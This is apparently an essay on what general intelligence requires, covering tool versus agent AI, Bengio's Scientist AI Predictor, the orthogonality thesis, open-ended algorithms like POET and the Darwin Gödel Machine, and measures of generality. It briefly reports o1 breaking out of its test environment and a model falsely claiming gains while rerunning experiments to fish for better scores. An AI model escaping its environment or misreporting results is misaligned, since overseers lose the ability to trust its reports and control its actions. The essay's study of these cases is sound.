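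Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, nevertheless classed the tool as a kind of oracle, one that makes plans and does not modify itself. *Tools want to become agents* raises another difficulty. If a user asks a very capable tool for the best plan, the plan can use the tool itself, so the best plan may be to run the tool as an agent. The user can still refuse to run it that way. But if a programmer can turn a tool into an agent by changing "explain" to "execute" in the last step, the two have the same ability to plan. It would be odd to call the agent generally intelligent but not the tool, although the tool needs someone to report how each step turned out.

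In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) places generality in a collection of systems, which he calls comprehensive AI services. Each system provides a service, such as translation or engineering design, and one of the services is building new systems for tasks that no existing system can do. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he said that "comprehensive" in the name plays the same role as "general" in AGI. Some of the services would be agents, but he regards agents as useful products of the collection, not as its driving force.

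This improves on the switchboard of specialists, which could not handle requests its makers had not foreseen. But people still have to notice what is missing and ask for it, as they do when they retrain a model. How much of the generality belongs to the AI therefore depends on how much work people have to do. If a one-sentence request is enough, most of the generality belongs to the AI, but much of it belongs to the engineers if they have to specify and test each new service.

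The most developed of these designs is the Scientist AI, conceived by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. LawZero, the nonprofit where he is scientific director, holds that agency depends on affordances (means of acting), goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which comes in degrees. It wants to pursue intelligence while limiting affordances and goal-directedness.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the central component, a Predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true given the evidence. Two features should keep it from having goals. First, the training data record most text as "this person wrote X" instead of as X, so the Predictor learns to explain what people say rather than imitate it. It can then predict a schemer's behavior without scheming itself. Second, training never rewards a prediction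 for what happens after someone uses it. A forecaster who earned a bonus whenever share prices fell would have a reason to make gloomy forecasts, but the Predictor would have no such incentive.

Their main result limits the chance that training will produce a dangerous Predictor anyway, such as one with a hidden plan that gives a long series of false assurances. In simplified form:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

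If we group all possible Predictors with about the same training error together, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor screens a chatbot's replies, and harm requires it to misjudge 100 crucial replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and errors caused by a single hidden goal wouldn't be independent. The proof takes only a few lines, so the safety argument depends almost entirely on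 whether C and R are small. Nobody can calculate either one directly, though testers could show R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band.

The theorem doesn't show that the Predictor would be generally intelligent, even if it shows that the Predictor would be safe. The claims about the Predictor's accuracy depend on ample data and computation, and the paper gives requirements for preparing the training data but no finished method. Bengio and colleagues also discuss the objection that a competitive system has to run experiments, gather information and use tools. They would leave those activities to people or to separate code with explicit, audited rules.

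The Predictor would then have no goals, but the complete system would pursue goals that people had written down. If we judge AI systems as a whole, the Scientist AI would therefore be an intelligence that pursues goals but has none of its own. According to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero is currently researching how to extend the design to agents.

### Whether tools will turn into agents

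Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will replace tools for two reasons, one economic and one about learning.

The economic reason is that people want results more than advice. Drivers want to reach their destination more than they want good directions. Having a person approve every step also slows the work down. If approval takes half the time of each trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. In chess contests between teams of people and programs, the people at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 their mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, likewise says that laboratories are making their AIs into agents because users want it. This is good evidence that companies will build agents, but not evidence about what intelligence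 consists of, since users want many things from an AI that have nothing to do with generality, such as politeness.

Gwern's more relevant claim is that an agent learns better than a tool because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a metal melts. If it gets results only from random temperatures, it will need roughly a thousand to narrow the answer to about one degree. If it can choose each test, it can start at 500, see whether the metal melts, and keep halving the range, which takes ten tests. Gwern's own examples include the Go program AlphaGo, which reached professional level by learning to predict human moves but surpassed people only after playing against itself. Gwern also argues, in a "trivial proof", that agents are at least as good as tools because an agent can always choose not to act and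 so do whatever a tool does.

The proof assumes, as Gwern acknowledges, that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. Language models are partial evidence against the broader claim, because they gained much of their breadth by predicting text that people had chosen for them. Karnofsky had also argued that a tool could tell its users what data to collect, which would work if the users were quick enough. Still, a system that could never choose a test would learn badly in many domains. But finding the melting point requires only the goal of finding it, which somebody else can assign, so the claim about learning doesn't imply that a system benefits from picking its own goals.

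### What the ease of conversion shows

Turning a chat model into an agent takes little engineering. The harness gives the model a goal, then repeatedly prompts it for the next action, carries out that action and reports the result. This basic loop can be a few lines of code, but with a weak model it tends to repeat steps without making progress, so most of the ability must come from the model. The model has to keep track of the goal, detect when a step has failed and find another way, and it learned much of this from text by and about people who pursue goals. Gwern had thought it mostly theoretical that a tool could contain dangerous planning of its own, until GPT-3, trained only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents.

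*Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Nobody had suggested that subgoal, but it served a task that people had set.

A system that can tell people what to do next in almost any task needs only a short program and some means of acting to do the task itself. This is a good reason to count the ability to pursue goals as part of general intelligence, because that ability seems to come largely from broad understanding. It is also a reason not to require that a system have goals of its own. The user supplies the goal in a sentence, and reading that sentence doesn't add to what the model knows or understands.

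### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in a 2012 paper, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant agent could aim to cure diseases or to make as many paper clips as possible, and becoming more intelligent would not in itself change its aim. The word "almost" allows for agents too simple to have certain goals, such as a dragonfly, which can't aim to prove a theorem.

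The thesis that intelligence and goals vary independently doesn't show that there can be intelligence without goals, or that every intelligent system has a goal. It concerns agents, which have goals by definition, so it leaves open whether an intelligent system has to be an agent at all. Drexler states the thesis and then adds, as a separate point, that not all intelligent systems are goal-seeking agents in the relevant sense. When LeCun said on a podcast that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are "two different things", he too was talking about which goals a system has, rather than whether it must have any.

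The thesis does conflict with one argument for including autonomous goal pursuit in general intelligence. If almost any final goal can go with high intelligence, no particular goal can be necessary for it. Anyone who thinks a general intelligence must aim at its own survival for its own sake therefore has to reject the thesis. Bruiger seems willing to, since he holds that the goals of living things are hardly arbitrary. He suggests that we can conceive of agents with arbitrary goals because a person's conscious tasks can differ from those of the biological organism.

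### Assigned goals and goals of one's own

These arguments point to a middle position, that a general intelligence must be able to pursue goals that others assign but need not have lasting goals of its own. Most people do both, so studying them can't test this position. But in 1984, the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described three patients with damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The patients had normal intellectual capacities and few or no problems with movement, but they did very little unless other people prompted them. They came close to pursuing only assigned goals, yet it would be strange to call their intelligence narrow.

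Like Molaison, they had lived normally before their illness, so having goals may still be necessary to become generally intelligent. They also still had bodies with needs, so Bruiger could say that things continued to matter to them. But their case suggests that an intelligence can remain general after it has mostly stopped setting its own goals.

Whether general intelligence requires the ability to pursue assigned goals depends on which tasks count. If only answering questions counts, an oracle can be fully general without carrying out a plan. If everything people do counts, the tasks include organizing a wedding and running an experiment, where each step depends on how the last one went. A system that couldn't keep to a goal would fail at these. Goal pursuit is then part of generality simply because many tasks need it, just as many need memory.

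Assigned goals become harder to tell apart from a system's own as the assignments get longer. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring agency separately from intelligence, along three dimensions: preference rigidity (keeping the same preferences whatever the task), independent operation (working without constant oversight), and goal persistence (continuing toward a goal despite obstacles). A system that works on someone else's project for ten years needs a great deal of persistence and independence, but it doesn't need rigid preferences. These might even make it less general, just as an architect who insists on a tower for every building can accept fewer commissions.

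Permission to change goals is also separate from intelligence. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what it has the authority to do, and raises the question of who may create or change its goals. Suppose two systems are equally good at recognizing that an assignment no longer makes sense and at proposing a better one, but one must ask before changing course. Having to ask gives that system less goal autonomy but does not make it less intelligent.

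The hardest case for the middle position is a very vague assignment, such as "do something worthwhile". To carry it out, a system has to find a project, judge whether it is worth doing, and replace it if it turns out badly. It can use some of the requester's standards, but the requester may be asking because they don't know what would be worthwhile. People can carry out such assignments, so a system that couldn't would lack a human ability. The middle position should therefore require a general intelligence to be able to choose goals when asked, though it can still allow the system to wait for a request.

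## Open-endedness: setting new problems and continuing to learn

An open-ended system would have to keep finding worthwhile projects forever, while someone told to "do something worthwhile" needs to find only one. A useful definition of open-endedness has to require more than endless output. It has to include the history of science but exclude shuffling a deck of cards, which gives a new order almost every time, because nobody learns anything from the hundredth shuffle.

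### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition of this kind. A system is open-ended for a particular observer if its products, which they call artifacts, are both novel and learnable. The artifacts could be research papers, aircraft designs or strategies for a game. They arrive one after another, and the observer uses the ones seen so far to predict later ones. The two conditions are:

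Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Here ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and E is the average over any randomness. Novelty requires that, if the observer's knowledge stays fixed, every future artifact is followed by a later one that is harder to predict. Learnability requires that the observer's prediction of any given artifact improves as they see more artifacts.

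Suppose a student reads a research group's papers in order and tries to predict the later ones. The table shows invented numbers for the student's average errors.

| Papers read so far | Error on paper 40 | Error on paper 60 | Error on paper 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 20 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 30 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The errors rise along each row, as novelty requires, and fall down each column, as learnability requires.

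A television showing white noise fails the first condition. An observer can learn how often each shade of gray appears, but later frames are no harder to predict on average than earlier ones. A television that repeats one ten-second clip fails both conditions. After the first showing, the observer predicts every frame perfectly, so the error stays at zero as the clip goes on and can't fall with more viewing. Hughes and colleagues also describe a noisy television that someone keeps switching to a new, arbitrary kind of noise. It may keep surprising the observer, but it isn't learnable, because the earlier kinds of noise provide no information about the next one.

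A research community can meet both conditions. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and modern particle physics harder still, but reading the earlier work makes the later work easier to predict. Taken strictly, the second condition fails if even one misleading paper makes a reader worse at predicting a later one. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version, in which such setbacks only have to be unlikely.

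"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" also allows a system to be open-ended for a limited time, since nobody can watch a system forever. Its example is AdA, an agent that learned to play games in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. AdA kept gaining surprising new abilities for about a month of training, and then the novelty began to level off.

The result also depends on the observer. A mouse might find a series of aircraft designs endlessly surprising but could never learn from them, while an alien expert could understand them all without being surprised by any. For an engineering student, the same designs could be both novel and learnable. A claim that an AI system is open-ended is therefore incomplete without a specified observer. Hughes and colleagues are mainly interested in human observers and let the observer decide which errors matter.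 A student reading papers, for instance, cares about predicting the method but not the font.

### Algorithms that create their own problems

Most machine learning trains a system toward a fixed target, which can leave it stuck. Suppose a robot in a maze earns reward for getting closer to the exit, and the exit is just behind a wall. The robot goes up to the wall and stays there, because every way around the wall first leads away from the exit.

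Novelty search keeps an archive of what earlier robots did in the maze and selects the robots whose behavior differs most from anything in it, regardless of how close they get to the exit. It then makes altered copies of them and repeats the process. Some of the copies may find the way around the wall. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, explain that the steps toward a good solution often don't resemble it, so nobody can tell in advance which ones to keep. However, a maze that never changes has a limited number of places to explore.

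Their own algorithm, POET, also changes the problems. It keeps a set of obstacle courses in a two-dimensional world and pairs each with a small neural network that controls a two-legged walker. The walker earns points mainly for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230. POET begins with flat ground and a network with random weights.

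Suppose one course has gaps up to 0.8 units wide and its walker scores 210. POET can make altered copies of a course once its walker scores at least 200, so it makes several, including one with gaps up to 1.2 units wide. It then tests a walker on each copy and rejects those where the score is below 50, which are too hard for now, or above 300, which are too easy. If the walker scores 90 on the course with wider gaps, that course qualifies. POET gives priority to the most unusual new courses and removes the oldest courses when the collection is full.

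Next, POET trains each walker on its own course. It makes 512 slightly different versions of the walker's network, scores them all, and shifts the weights toward the versions that did best. It also tries walkers on one another's courses from time to time. If a walker that learned to climb over stumps crosses the gaps on another course better than that course's current walker, it replaces that walker. Then the cycle starts again.

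POET produced courses that its walkers could solve but that the same training method could not solve directly. Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on three of these courses, five times each. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, all far below the 230 needed to count as solving a course. The new walkers learned to move forward and then stop before the first serious obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling. Raising the difficulty step by step toward the chosen course also failed. Wang and colleagues found that swapping walkers between courses was essential to POET's success.

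This is good evidence that inventing problems can help in solving them. However, POET could vary only five features of the ground, such as the height of stumps, and each had a maximum. It couldn't switch from walking to a different kind of task, such as swimming. Hughes and colleagues point out that POET will stop producing anything new once its walkers can handle every terrain it can generate.

### Agents that invent goals or rewrite their own code

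Language models have made it easier to search a wider range of problems. Hughes and colleagues describe Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Voyager chooses its own tasks, although its designers gave it that job. A language model proposes the next task and writes a program to carry it out, improving the program over several attempts. Voyager saves working programs in a library and combines them into more complicated skills. The model's weights do not change during this process.

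An agent that invents goals needs a way to tell good ones from bad. Surprise alone is a poor guide, because an agent that seeks out whatever it predicts worst may spend all its time watching static. A better rule is to prefer goals on which the agent is making progress, and POET's score limits of 50 and 300 are a crude version of this. Another option is to use a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting, since it was trained on so much text about what interests them.

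Some agents change themselves instead of their tasks. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system starts with an archive containing one simple coding agent. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

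After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. Two of its ancestors scored worse than their own parents, so a system that kept only the best version so far would have discarded them. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose among them. These changes also helped when Zhang and colleagues swapped in a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raising its score from 19% to 59.5%.

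The Darwin Gödel Machine improved only its harness. The weights of the underlying model, the rules for choosing parents and the test all stayed fixed. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent can also rewrite the procedure it uses to come up with improvements. What it learned about improving itself on paper reviewing and robotics carried over to grading mathematics. But Zhang and colleagues state that these results do not establish unbounded improvement. A system improved against a fixed test has nothing left to gain once it scores 100%, so it would need a source of new tests to continue, as POET has for its walkers.

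### Whether general intelligence has to be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues claim that any artificial *superhuman* intelligence must be open-ended. By definition, a superhuman intelligence does a wide range of tasks better than any human. People and societies build up knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that couldn't do the same would not surpass them.

They do not make this claim about human-level general intelligence, and their examples show that a system can have one property without the other. AlphaGo was open-ended for expert Go players, because its training kept producing strategies that surprised and taught them, but it could only play Go. Language models were general by comparison, but Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that they were not open-ended, because a model learns from a fixed set of data and an observer who had learned the same data would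 eventually find nothing new in its output.

This argument underestimates how much one can learn by reasoning from fixed knowledge. The basic assumptions of arithmetic fit on a page, yet people who know them thoroughly are still surprised by new theorems. Hughes and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that a model might recombine ideas endlessly if something outside it could test which combinations were valid. A program that checks proofs is such a test, and AI has since made its most striking discoveries in mathematics.

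The claim about superhuman intelligence is right if invention is one of the tasks that count, but it supports requiring only an ability to invent, which could still run out some day. People also keep creating new kinds of work, so a system that stopped developing would eventually fall behind them. It could keep up through continual learning, by picking up whatever people came up with, without producing anything new itself.

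Biological evolution is open-ended but isn't a general intelligence, which suggests that open-endedness alone isn't enough. According to *Enhanced POET* (Wang et al., 2020), evolution has produced new things for billions of years by creating problems along with their solutions. Tall trees, for example, created the problem of reaching their leaves, which giraffes and caterpillars solve in different ways. Biologists find the results surprising and can learn from them. Yet evolution isn't an agent. It doesn't predict anything or choose one mutation over another for its expected effects, and nobody can give it a task. Still, Wang and colleagues note that it is the only process that has ever produced human-level intelligence, which makes it a promising model for building a general intelligence.

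A single person is the opposite case, generally intelligent but perhaps not open-ended. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that people are distinctive because they copy one another accurately enough for knowledge to build up over generations. On this view, the unit of human intelligence is a "collective brain" rather than an individual mind. Someone who grew up without teachers, books or inherited tools would probably invent a few useful things and then use them for the rest of their life.

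Hughes and colleagues suggest that one person can be open-ended to themselves, through a series of sudden insights that each build on the last. But they observe that memory limits how long this can continue. Someone reading ever harder encyclopedia articles will eventually forget the early ones, and an article on the chain rule makes little sense to a reader who no longer knows what a derivative is. Writing, which is part of culture, gets around this limit.

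The isolated person could still cope with unfamiliar problems and learn new skills, so it would be strange to deny that their intelligence was general. Endless novelty is therefore too much to require of an individual. It is fairer to require that a general intelligence be able to add something new and learnable to a culture that supports it. AI systems should get the same support, since human scientists also start from other people's methods and questions.

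### Solving, inventing and choosing

Adding to knowledge takes several abilities. Solving a problem means answering a question that someone has already stated. Inventing means coming up with a new idea, such as a method or a concept. Choosing means deciding which questions deserve effort before the answers are known. Bernhard Riemann chose well in 1859 when he raised the question now called the Riemann hypothesis, although he couldn't answer it. The AI systems behind its proof in 2026, which Faisal mentions in *ARC Prize 2026*, did not have to recognize its importance, because mathematicians had been pointing it out for more than a century.

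OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 is the largest body of evidence on solving problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) reports that the papers contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore made at least some progress on roughly 9% of them.

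Some of the problems may have been open only because few people had tried them. But serious attempts to solve others with known methods had failed, so solving those probably took some invention too. This is strong evidence against the view that AI can only repeat what people have written. We learn little about whether AI can choose problems, because people supplied these. The model didn't even need to judge which of the 4,000 were promising, since it was practical to try them all.

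That approach works only when someone has already made a good list. Anyone can produce endless new questions in mathematics, such as whether a particular digit of pi not yet computed is even, but almost none of them are worth answering. A system that posed and answered such questions forever would produce correct, new results, but mathematicians would learn nothing useful from them.

AI research provides a harder test of invention, because a new method has to work in practice. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to devise a new way of training language models. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method designed by people, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen that method, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

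GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for slower training and left out improvements that broke the spirit of the task. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed it did. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

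Part of the difficulty was carrying out ideas rather than coming up with them. Newer models that were probably trained on descriptions of the human method still didn't match it, though GPT-6 Astra came closest by rebuilding part of it. A low score on this test therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks inventiveness. But Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw a similar pattern when it had agents compete to train a small language model in fewer steps. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no agent produced a fundamentally new method.

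In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting changes in tabular data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

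The agents handled all the engineering, from repairing faulty computers to running hundreds of experiments. They also had reasonable ideas, since the graders said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents gave up on these hypotheses after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other found that a few possible signals didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed, which its grader called "a huge leap". Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

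Criticism didn't help much. The agents had another copy of the model review their drafts. It raised many of the same objections as the human graders and never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

These failures look more like bad choices than a shortage of ideas. People had chosen the question, but the agent still had to decide which hypothesis to keep pursuing and when an approach had failed. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, reports that the team disagrees about this. Some think the agents lacked creativity, and others think they became locked into an early conclusion and couldn't use feedback.

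The study is small, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness and saw much the same failures. They did not test the stronger models that came out in the autumn, so the results describe the models of mid-2026.

More recent reports on research inside AI companies seem to conflict over how much of its direction people choose. The *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute published on November 30, 2026, says that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. In June, however, Anthropic said that people made fewer than 10% of the decisions about direction between major shifts in approach, according to The Decoder.

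Both can be true, because decisions differ so much in importance. A researcher who picks a project makes one decision, and an agent working on it may make a hundred about which experiment to run next. The agent would then have made 99% of the decisions, even if the researcher's mattered most. Anthropic's figure also leaves out the major shifts, where choosing a question is hardest.

AI can greatly speed up research without choosing its own questions. The faster progress at Anthropic that Patel cited is probably an example, although the size of the speedup is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's estimate as 1.3 to 3 times. Much of AI's research work has a clear measure of success, such as how fast a program runs, and people can choose that measure.

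Choosing which questions to ask is also the hardest of these abilities to test. A tester can check a proof, or compare a new method with what is already known, as Epoch AI did. But it may take years to learn whether a question was worth asking, and the answer depends partly on what people care about. ARC-AGI-4, which focuses on invention, will face some of the same difficulty. One possible test would mix questions from AI systems with questions from researchers, hide who wrote which, and let experts pick the ones they would spend a year on. This would measure only what experts find promising at the time, and they have often been wrong about which questions would be fruitful.

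## Whether generality is a matter of degree

Abilities that come in degrees don't always add up to a property that does. People differ in how much they invent, how fast they learn and how much they can do, but this doesn't by itself show that generality comes in degrees too. A bridge gets longer every day while workers build it, but whether it reaches the far bank is not a matter of degree.

There are four main positions. On the graded view, generality is a single quantity, so any two systems can be ranked. On the profile view, it is several quantities that don't combine into a single ranking, much as one car can be faster and another cheaper to run without either being better overall. On the threshold view, a system either has generality or lacks it. On the cluster view, "general" refers to a group of features that usually occur together, and there is no exact number a system must have.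 The word "city" works this way. Cities tend to have many people, tall buildings and their own government, but some lack one of these.

### How evenly a system succeeds

The simplest way to measure degrees of generality would be to rate a system as more general the less its scores vary across tasks. Hernández-Orallo pointed out two problems with this in 2019. A system that fails at everything has no variation, so it would count as perfectly general. And a system that scores 6, 6, 4 and 6 would count as less general than one that scores 3, 3, 2 and 3, because its scores vary more, even though each is twice as high.

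Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, therefore bring in difficulty. On their account, a fully general system solves every task up to some level of difficulty and fails only above it. They plot ψ(h), the share of tasks a system solves at each difficulty h, and calculate:

Ψ = the area under ψ(h)

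M = the area under h × ψ(h)

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Ψ is the system's capability, and M is higher when more of its successes are on hard tasks. Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread. If a system solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond, Ψ is 5 and M is 12.5, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Moving some successes from easy tasks to hard ones raises M but leaves Ψ the same, so the spread grows and generality falls.

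The table gives some invented systems tested on difficulties from 0 to 10.

| What the system solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| 80% up to 5, 20% from 5 to 10 | 5 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 50% at every level | 5 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 70% at every level | 7 | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| everything up to 2, nothing harder | 2 | 0 | infinite |

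The system in the fourth row is the most capable, but it fails at 30% of even the easiest tasks. The last system can do very little but is perfectly general up to its limit. A system that solves nothing also has a spread of zero, so the generality score means little without the capability score. Even this graded measure needs two numbers, which is a point in favor of the profile view.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, animals and AI systems. To compare different tests, they rescaled generality to run from −1 to 1, where 0 means difficulty makes no difference to success. (Their printed formula takes the square root of a negative number whenever generality is above 0, so it needs a correction.) On a set of 23 mazes, 496 people averaged 0.31, and about 13% scored below 0, which means they failed more on the easier mazes.

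In another test, 48 people and 12 computer programs continued series of letters. The people's generality averaged 0.45. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series of the kind they were built for but failed easy series of other kinds. In a test of recognizing distorted objects, people were more general than macaques and six neural networks. But on a simple game of learning from rewards, programs were more general than people of similar capability. In a memory test, ten rats had to remember up to 72 smells. They did about equally well however many smells there were, so their generality was close to 0.

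These AI systems are much older than today's language models, but METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that a more recent model was uneven too. It reliably solved some tasks near its time horizon and reliably failed others. But those tasks were similar only in how long they take people, so some may have been much harder for a model than others.

The measure always depends on the choice of difficulty scale, which is a weakness. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is hard for people but trivial for a calculator, so a calculator looks erratic on a human scale of difficulty. The choice of tasks matters just as much. If we tested a chess engine only on chess problems, it would probably solve all but the hardest and so score as highly general. The measure shows how evenly a system succeeds within whatever range of tasks the evaluator chooses.

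### Levels of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality by how many domains a system covers. Their scale has five levels above zero.

| Level | What the system can do | Systems they rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one task, such as a single game | AlphaGo |
| 2 | a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's driverless cars |
| 3 | several domains that need different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
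| 4 | most domains of human thinking | none |
| 5 | all of them | none |

The grid from Morris and colleagues has only two columns for generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call it a valuable starting point, but say that generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property". They argue that a forecast of a system's impact depends on how general the system is.

Five levels serve that purpose better than two columns, but the scale counts domains without comparing them. One system might handle law and poetry while another handles chemistry and music, and both would be at level 3. This is a reasonable rough classification, but it doesn't show that the two systems have the same amount of anything.

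### How the averaging rule decides the ranking

Anyone who wants a single score from a profile needs a rule for combining the numbers. Suppose one system scores 90, 90 and 0 in three domains and another scores 60 in all three. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 60 for both. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the scores, is 0 for the first system and 60 for the second. The harmonic mean, which is three divided by the sum of 1/score, is lowered even more by low scores. The rank of the third system in the table also depends on the rule, even though that system has no zeros.

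| Rule | 90, 90, 0 | 90, 90, 30 | 60, 60, 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 62 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 54 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 30 | 60 |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean that Hendrycks and colleagues used for their ten-domain score, because it lets great strength in one domain make up for a complete lack of ability in another. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", meaning adequate ability in every essential domain. The proposed measure uses a formula that covers all three means:

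mean(p) = (the average of s^p)^(1/p)

Here s stands for the score in each domain. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 gives the harmonic mean, while the geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4's score falls from 27 to 7, and GPT-5's falls from 58 to 24. (The ten domain scores for GPT-5 actually add up to 57.)

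Much of GPT-5's drop comes from its score of zero for storing long-term memories. A true geometric mean would be 0, but Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of the full score, which gives 16. Using a hundredth would give about 39, so the result depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of replacement value.

Fourati also tried raising only the memory score, to 30, which increased the combined score substantially. By the same formula, the geometric mean rises from 16 to about 55, while the arithmetic mean rises by only three points. A harness that saved notes might be enough to raise the memory score this much. It would be odd if the notes more than tripled a model's generality, though they would certainly make it more useful.

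Fourati also applied the measure to 17 other benchmarks, and Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, came first with 67%. One of these benchmarks consists of very hard math contest problems, on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 23% and the other three models scored under 2%. Because the measure penalizes low scores, this test has a lot of influence on the result. Yet most people would also score close to zero on it, and nobody would conclude from that that their intelligence lacks coherence. A low score can mean that a system lacks an ability or just that the testers chose hard questions.

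The stricter rules also give questionable scores to some people. A person blind from birth may score zero for visual processing, and Henry Molaison would have scored close to zero for storing new memories. The geometric mean would put both their overall scores at or near zero, although each could reason about almost any everyday subject. But a person who could hold nothing in mind for even a second could hardly do anything else, so some gaps do cancel out other strengths. Whether a gap matters that much depends on how many other abilities need the missing one, which no averaging rule can determine.

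### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks the search for a scale of generality is mistaken. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone could explain. In his view, no mind is partly a universal explainer.

He models this on what he calls the jump to universality, in which a small change turns a limited system into one that can do everything of a certain kind. Roman numerals become unwieldy for large numbers and eventually need new symbols, whereas we can write any whole number with ten digits and the rule that a digit's place determines its value. A notation that stops at a billion covers a thousand times as many numbers as one that stops at a million, but it is no closer to covering them all.

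Deutsch also argues that no kind of mind could be more general than ours. Suppose an alien understood something that no human could. If it had more memory or thought faster, people could catch up with paper, computers and time. If its brain ran a better program, people could run that program too. This last step relies on the Turing universality that Hassabis used to defend human generality, but people can follow a program without understanding it.

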